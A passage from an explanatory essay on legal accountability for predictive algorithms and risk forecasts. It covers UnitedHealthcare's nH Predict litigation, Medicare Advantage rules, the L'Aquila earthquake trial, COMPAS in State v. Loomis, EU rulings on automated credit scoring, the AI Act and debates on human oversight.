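Patients who appeal also differ from those who do not. Some have stronger cases, and some have a relative with time to pursue the appeal. The daughter of one UnitedHealthcare patient told Ross and Herman that she made about 100 phone calls after the insurer stopped paying for her mother's nursing home. Patients who give up may have weaker cases, or they may be too ill to continue.

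A reversal does not always prove that the first decision was wrong. An appeal can include records that the first reviewer did not have, and an insurer may give in because fighting costs more than paying. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. This alarming rate suggests that many people who did not appeal would have won. But when almost every appeal succeeds, the results do little to distinguish good denials from bad ones.

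An insurer could even lower its reversal rate without treating most patients any better, if it approved only the requests of people who would otherwise appeal successfully. Patients who never appeal would gain nothing. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The group said it aimed to make the correct decision early, but the Senate staff suspected that it was more interested in likely appeals than in wrongful denials generally.

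Reviewing a sample of denials avoids most of these problems. The inspector general did this for prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. That sample covered many kinds of care and predated naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare, so 13% is not nH Predict's error rate. To measure that rate, clinicians who hadn't seen the forecast would have to judge how many days each patient needed.

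### The case in late 2026

In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The surviving claims therefore depend mainly on who or what made the decisions, and UnitedHealthcare could have broken such a promise even if the program was perfectly accurate.

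In March 2026, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court allowed this because the claims concern the insurer's contractual promises.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies any liability and most of the allegations but confirms some dates. Frank Perry received notice on 10 May 2023 that his cover would end, and won his appeal three days later. A new notice followed on 15 May, and he lost both appeals against it. Another patient, Jackie Martin, did not appeal. The appeal statistics therefore include one success and two failures from Perry's case but leave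 out Martin's.

At the time of that filing, the court had not certified a class, so the case covered only the named patients. Three days earlier, a magistrate judge had extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The court had made no finding on how accurate nH Predict is or whether it determined anyone's cover. The judge in Walter's case had found only that her insurer owed her money.

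### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules in 2023, effective January 2024. Under the new rules, a Medicare Advantage insurer may deny care in a nursing facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. It may apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In February 2024 CMS added that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but must decide whether care is medically necessary based on "the individual patient's circumstances".

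On paper, this forbids using the average for similar patients as a limit. The Senate staff objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep a predicted date from influencing the person who judges a patient's circumstances. CMS had also declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used in each decision, because it thought the information was not worth the extra work. Without that information, an inspector may see only that a doctor signed the denial. The staff proposed that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools, and that their internal committees make rules to keep the tools from influencing reviewers.

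Five months after the rule took effect, naviHealth was still denying 14% of requests for nursing facilities, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. The inspector general asked CMS to find out why the rates differ, and CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. In July 2026 a Democratic and a Republican senator demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*). In their letter to UnitedHealthcare (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026), the senators acknowledge that the large insurers say they are making prior authorization less burdensome.

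## Who answers in law for a wrong forecast

The Lokken lawsuit over nH Predict depends mainly on what UnitedHealthcare promised its members, and much less on whether the forecasts were wrong. A careful forecaster can still be wrong, so courts often ask how people made the forecast, what they told others about it and who relied on it. Judges had to answer these questions about human experts before software.

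### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

From December 2008, small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. The strongest so far, on 30 March, had a magnitude of 4.1. Giampaolo Giuliani, who measured radon gas in the area, was predicting a major earthquake, while the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more tremors. The national Civil Protection Department called experts to a meeting in the city on 31 March.

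Just before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television station that the tremors were normal for the area and posed no danger. He also said, incorrectly, that the steady release of energy was a good sign. He did not correct these statements at the press conference afterwards.

Families in L'Aquila had long taught their children to leave the house after a strong tremor. Two more tremors struck on the night of 5 April, but some people stayed indoors. At 3.32 the next morning, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

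In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake and sentenced each to six years in prison. *Convicted for poor science communication*, published by Science in the net, explains that they were charged with giving the public a wrong picture of the risk, not with failing to predict the earthquake. The judge, Marco Billi, agreed that nobody could have predicted it, according to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L’Aquila earthquake trial* (2013). He held that the defendants should still have analysed the risk properly, and that they had taken part in a "media operation" to calm people.

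Thousands of scientists signed petitions against the trial. *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012), a commentary on the verdict, calls their reaction well intentioned but misinformed, and argues that experts have a duty to communicate clearly with the public. Crispi reports a more specific objection from legal scholars, that Billi never established what a competent seismologist would have said instead and appointed no experts to find out.

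An appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014, finding no evidence that a better scientific assessment had been possible at the time. The experts had said that nobody can predict earthquakes, which does not imply that none will happen. The civil protection authorities had the job of informing the public, so the experts were not liable for what De Bernardinis said on television. The court held him responsible because he had given an opinion on a scientific question before hearing from the scientists and had reassured people without good reason, but it cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals in November 2015 (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld his conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015)).

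The appeal ruling separates blame for being wrong from blame for careless advice. Suppose a destructive earthquake follows one in every 1,000 such series of tremors. An expert who gives those odds has described the risk correctly, even if the earthquake comes. An official who says there is no danger describes the risk wrongly all 1,000 times, but people die because of that assurance only once, and prosecutors will investigate only that case. They may be tempted to blame the expert too, because in hindsight a risk of one in 1,000 looks like a warning that everybody missed.

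Because De Bernardinis could affect what residents did but not the earthquake itself, the courts had to ask whether each victim had found his words reassuring, had stayed indoors because of them, and would otherwise still have been outside when the earthquake struck at 3.32. The appeal judges convicted him over 13 deaths and acquitted him over 16, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In a later civil case, judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced seven students who died, and refused their families compensation (L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*).

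Even the narrower conviction has critics. Crispi objects that the appeal court treated an earthquake that nobody could rule out as one that De Bernardinis could have foreseen. In the round table *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), Domenico Notaro doubts that criminal law can deal with failures caused by how a whole organisation works. But De Bernardinis could easily have waited for the meeting before he spoke, whereas the experts could not have produced a reliable forecast.

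### A secret score in a sentencing hearing

The experts in L'Aquila could at least explain their reasoning in court, but nobody in the courtroom could explain the risk score given to Eric Loomis, who had received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin for attempting to flee the police. The score came from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, and its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected that the program took his gender into account.

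In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant. Judges may consider a COMPAS score but must not rely on it exclusively, and they must receive written warnings with it (Citron, *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*). The warnings have to mention that the method is secret and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin (Today's General Counsel, *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*). The court also noted concerns about how the program's risk factors correlate with race (Urban Milwaukee, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*).

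These limits are weak. A judge who reads that a score may be unreliable does not learn how unreliable it is, or whether it is more likely to be too high or too low. An appeal court also cannot easily tell how much weight the judge gave the score. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, argues that the ruling failed to protect due process.

The Wisconsin court could have ordered an external validation of COMPAS without exposing Northpointe's secret. Comparing old scores with what offenders did after their release would have shown how accurate the scores were for groups of offenders in the state. It would not have explained why Loomis's own score was high, which he would have needed to know to find a mistake in his case.

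### When producing a score counts as a decision

European data protection law gives people more protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. But a company that only supplies scores can argue that its customers make the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a credit score produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights.

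The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would say that it had made no decision and the bank could not explain a number it had not calculated.

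Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include a right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The court did not find that SCHUFA's score was inaccurate.

The conclusion rests on a factual finding about what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the rate at which bank staff override the score matters legally. If they approved half of all applicants with low scores, SCHUFA could argue that its score was only one piece of evidence. The judges set no threshold, so it is unclear how many overrides would be enough, and a bank could arrange a few for appearance's sake. Still, the test is based on how people use a forecast, which is more informative than whether a human signed the refusal. Under a similar rule in the United States, naviHealth's target of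 keeping stays within 1% of the forecast would be strong evidence against the company.

### What a company has to explain

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company later gave her information showing very good credit, although its actual profile had treated her as unable to pay the €10.

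The judges ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. The explanation must be short and clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company used, and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that it would have accepted them if they had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

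Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the method stayed secret and judges received a warning.

An explanation helps people find errors in their own records, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. It does not show whether the model is accurate, because a company can explain a bad rule as clearly as a good one. In the address example, applicants who learn from an explanation that moving lowers their scores may stay longer at one address without becoming more likely to pay their bills, which would make time at an address a worse predictor.

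### Who has which duty under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties that apply before anyone complains. They cover high-risk systems, which include programs that score people's credit, select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

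| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Follow the instructions, use suitable input data and monitor the system |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
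| Explanation | Tell the deployer how to interpret the output | Explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected |

The right to an explanation under the Act is broader than Article 22 in one respect. It also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help, so a deployer cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

The Act requires accuracy but sets no minimum score. The accuracy figure a provider reports may not hold where the deployer uses the system, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. Logs would help investigators more than that figure, since they could show how often staff departed from a forecast.

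None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until then, Europeans challenging a score must rely mostly on older laws such as the GDPR. Even afterwards, fines for breaking the rules will go to the state, and the Act itself gives the person harmed no compensation.

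### The moral crumple zone

Human oversight can also determine who gets the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame for a failure although they had little control over the system. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

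One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Investigators nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

A nurse with a sepsis alert could end up in the same position. With Epic's second version, it could take about 30 alerts to find one case of sepsis. If each alert takes five minutes to check, finding that case takes two and a half hours. A nurse who skips some alerts to care for other patients will eventually skip a true one, and the hospital will have a record of a warning that the nurse ignored.

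De Bernardinis is a less clear example. After the appeal, the prosecutor complained that the verdict put all the blame on him and the civil protection authorities. But De Bernardinis chose his own words, and no machine or expert had told him there was no danger. Elish's term fits better when people lack the time, information or authority to act differently.

### Can people provide the oversight that laws require?

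Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, though research suggests they often can't. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in charge instead of showing that the system works.

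Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the justification and evidence. This would move responsibility from the caseworker to the agency that chose the system.

The bail judges' overrides support much of Green's criticism. But the Colorado trial suggests that people can sometimes provide useful oversight, so an agency needs to test whether its own staff do.

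*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A naviHealth case manager who could lose their job for departing from the forecast would, in practice, lack the power to change what happens. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which partly overlaps with these conditions, but it does not require deployers to show that their overseers catch errors.

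Human involvement is also valuable for reasons other than accuracy, because a person can listen to an applicant, give reasons and take responsibility for the answer. This is a good argument for letting people speak to somebody who can change a decision, but it hardly justifies having an official approve hundreds of scores a day without meeting anyone.

### The case against predictive optimization

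In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues question whether organisations should use many of the systems that predict people's futures with machine learning and base decisions on those predictions at all. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important systems to study, including COMPAS.

They raise seven objections and find that these apply to all eight systems:

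- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- Developers often predict something other than what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The population or its behaviour may change.
- Individual lives are hard to predict.
- A model may work worse for some groups than for others.
- People often cannot contest its output.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

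They conclude that developers should have to show that a system does no harm, instead of leaving critics to prove that it does.

Each objection is well supported, as the radiotherapy example and the Fragile Families contest illustrate. But every way of making these decisions has faults, including leaving them to people. A county that drops its risk score still has to choose which families to investigate, and two randomized trials in child protection found signs of less harm to children when staff could see a score. These results are consistent with putting the burden of proof on developers, and they show that some systems might be able to meet it.

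Developers often answer such criticism by saying that a human always decides. SCHUFA said this about lenders, naviHealth about its doctors and Toronto's officials about decisions on their beaches. The defence can be true, but it weakens the claims that help sell these systems. If people review each case, the model saves less work, and its accuracy in a test does not measure how good the final decisions are. If people nearly always follow the model, its errors become the organisation's errors. An organisation that uses this defence should therefore publish how often its staff depart from the forecast and how those cases turn out.

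### Comparing the remedies

There is good evidence, especially from the COVID-19 hub, that published track records expose weak forecasts. But an average score can hide failures in rare situations. Publishing a record is also harder for decisions about individuals. For example, when a lender refuses someone a loan, nobody learns how much that person would have repaid.

Outside tests have the strongest record for models that companies sell, as the studies of Epic's first sepsis model show. But organisations may not act on the results, and many were still using that model four years after the Michigan study. Buyers could make a local test a condition of the contract and repeat it as their patients and records change.

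The evidence for having models abstain on unfamiliar cases is weaker. Suppose a model would get 900 of 1,000 cases right, but it leaves 100 difficult ones to people. If it would have got 60 of those right, its accuracy on the cases it does answer rises from 90% to 93.3%. The overall result improves only if people get more than 60 of the difficult cases right. The model also has to recognise which cases are difficult, and a check on a model's inputs would probably have missed Hurricane Lee.

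Appeals correct some errors, but most Medicare Advantage patients never appealed their nursing facility denials. Appeals can also be slow. The applicant in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018, and the European judges ruled more than five years later. And people appeal only against decisions they know have hurt them. If a model misses a patient's sepsis, the patient has no score to contest, and a child whom an agency wrongly leaves at home is unlikely to appeal. Organisations need to check samples of all their decisions to find such errors.

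Making developers liable would give them a reason to test their models and describe them honestly, but there is little direct evidence yet of how well liability works for forecasts. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage have to show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was negligent. In some cases a court can presume a defect, such as when the company fails to disclose evidence after a court order. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who lost money because of a refused loan.

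A court would still have to decide what makes a forecasting model defective. If a model puts the risk of sepsis at 10% for each of 100 patients, about ten of them should develop it, so those ten cases do not show that the model is faulty. Holding developers liable for every missed case but not for false alarms would also push them to issue more false alarms. It makes more sense to hold them liable for claims that their tests do not support, or for hiding known weaknesses. The Italian appeal court similarly judged De Bernardinis by what he told people and what he had done to check it.
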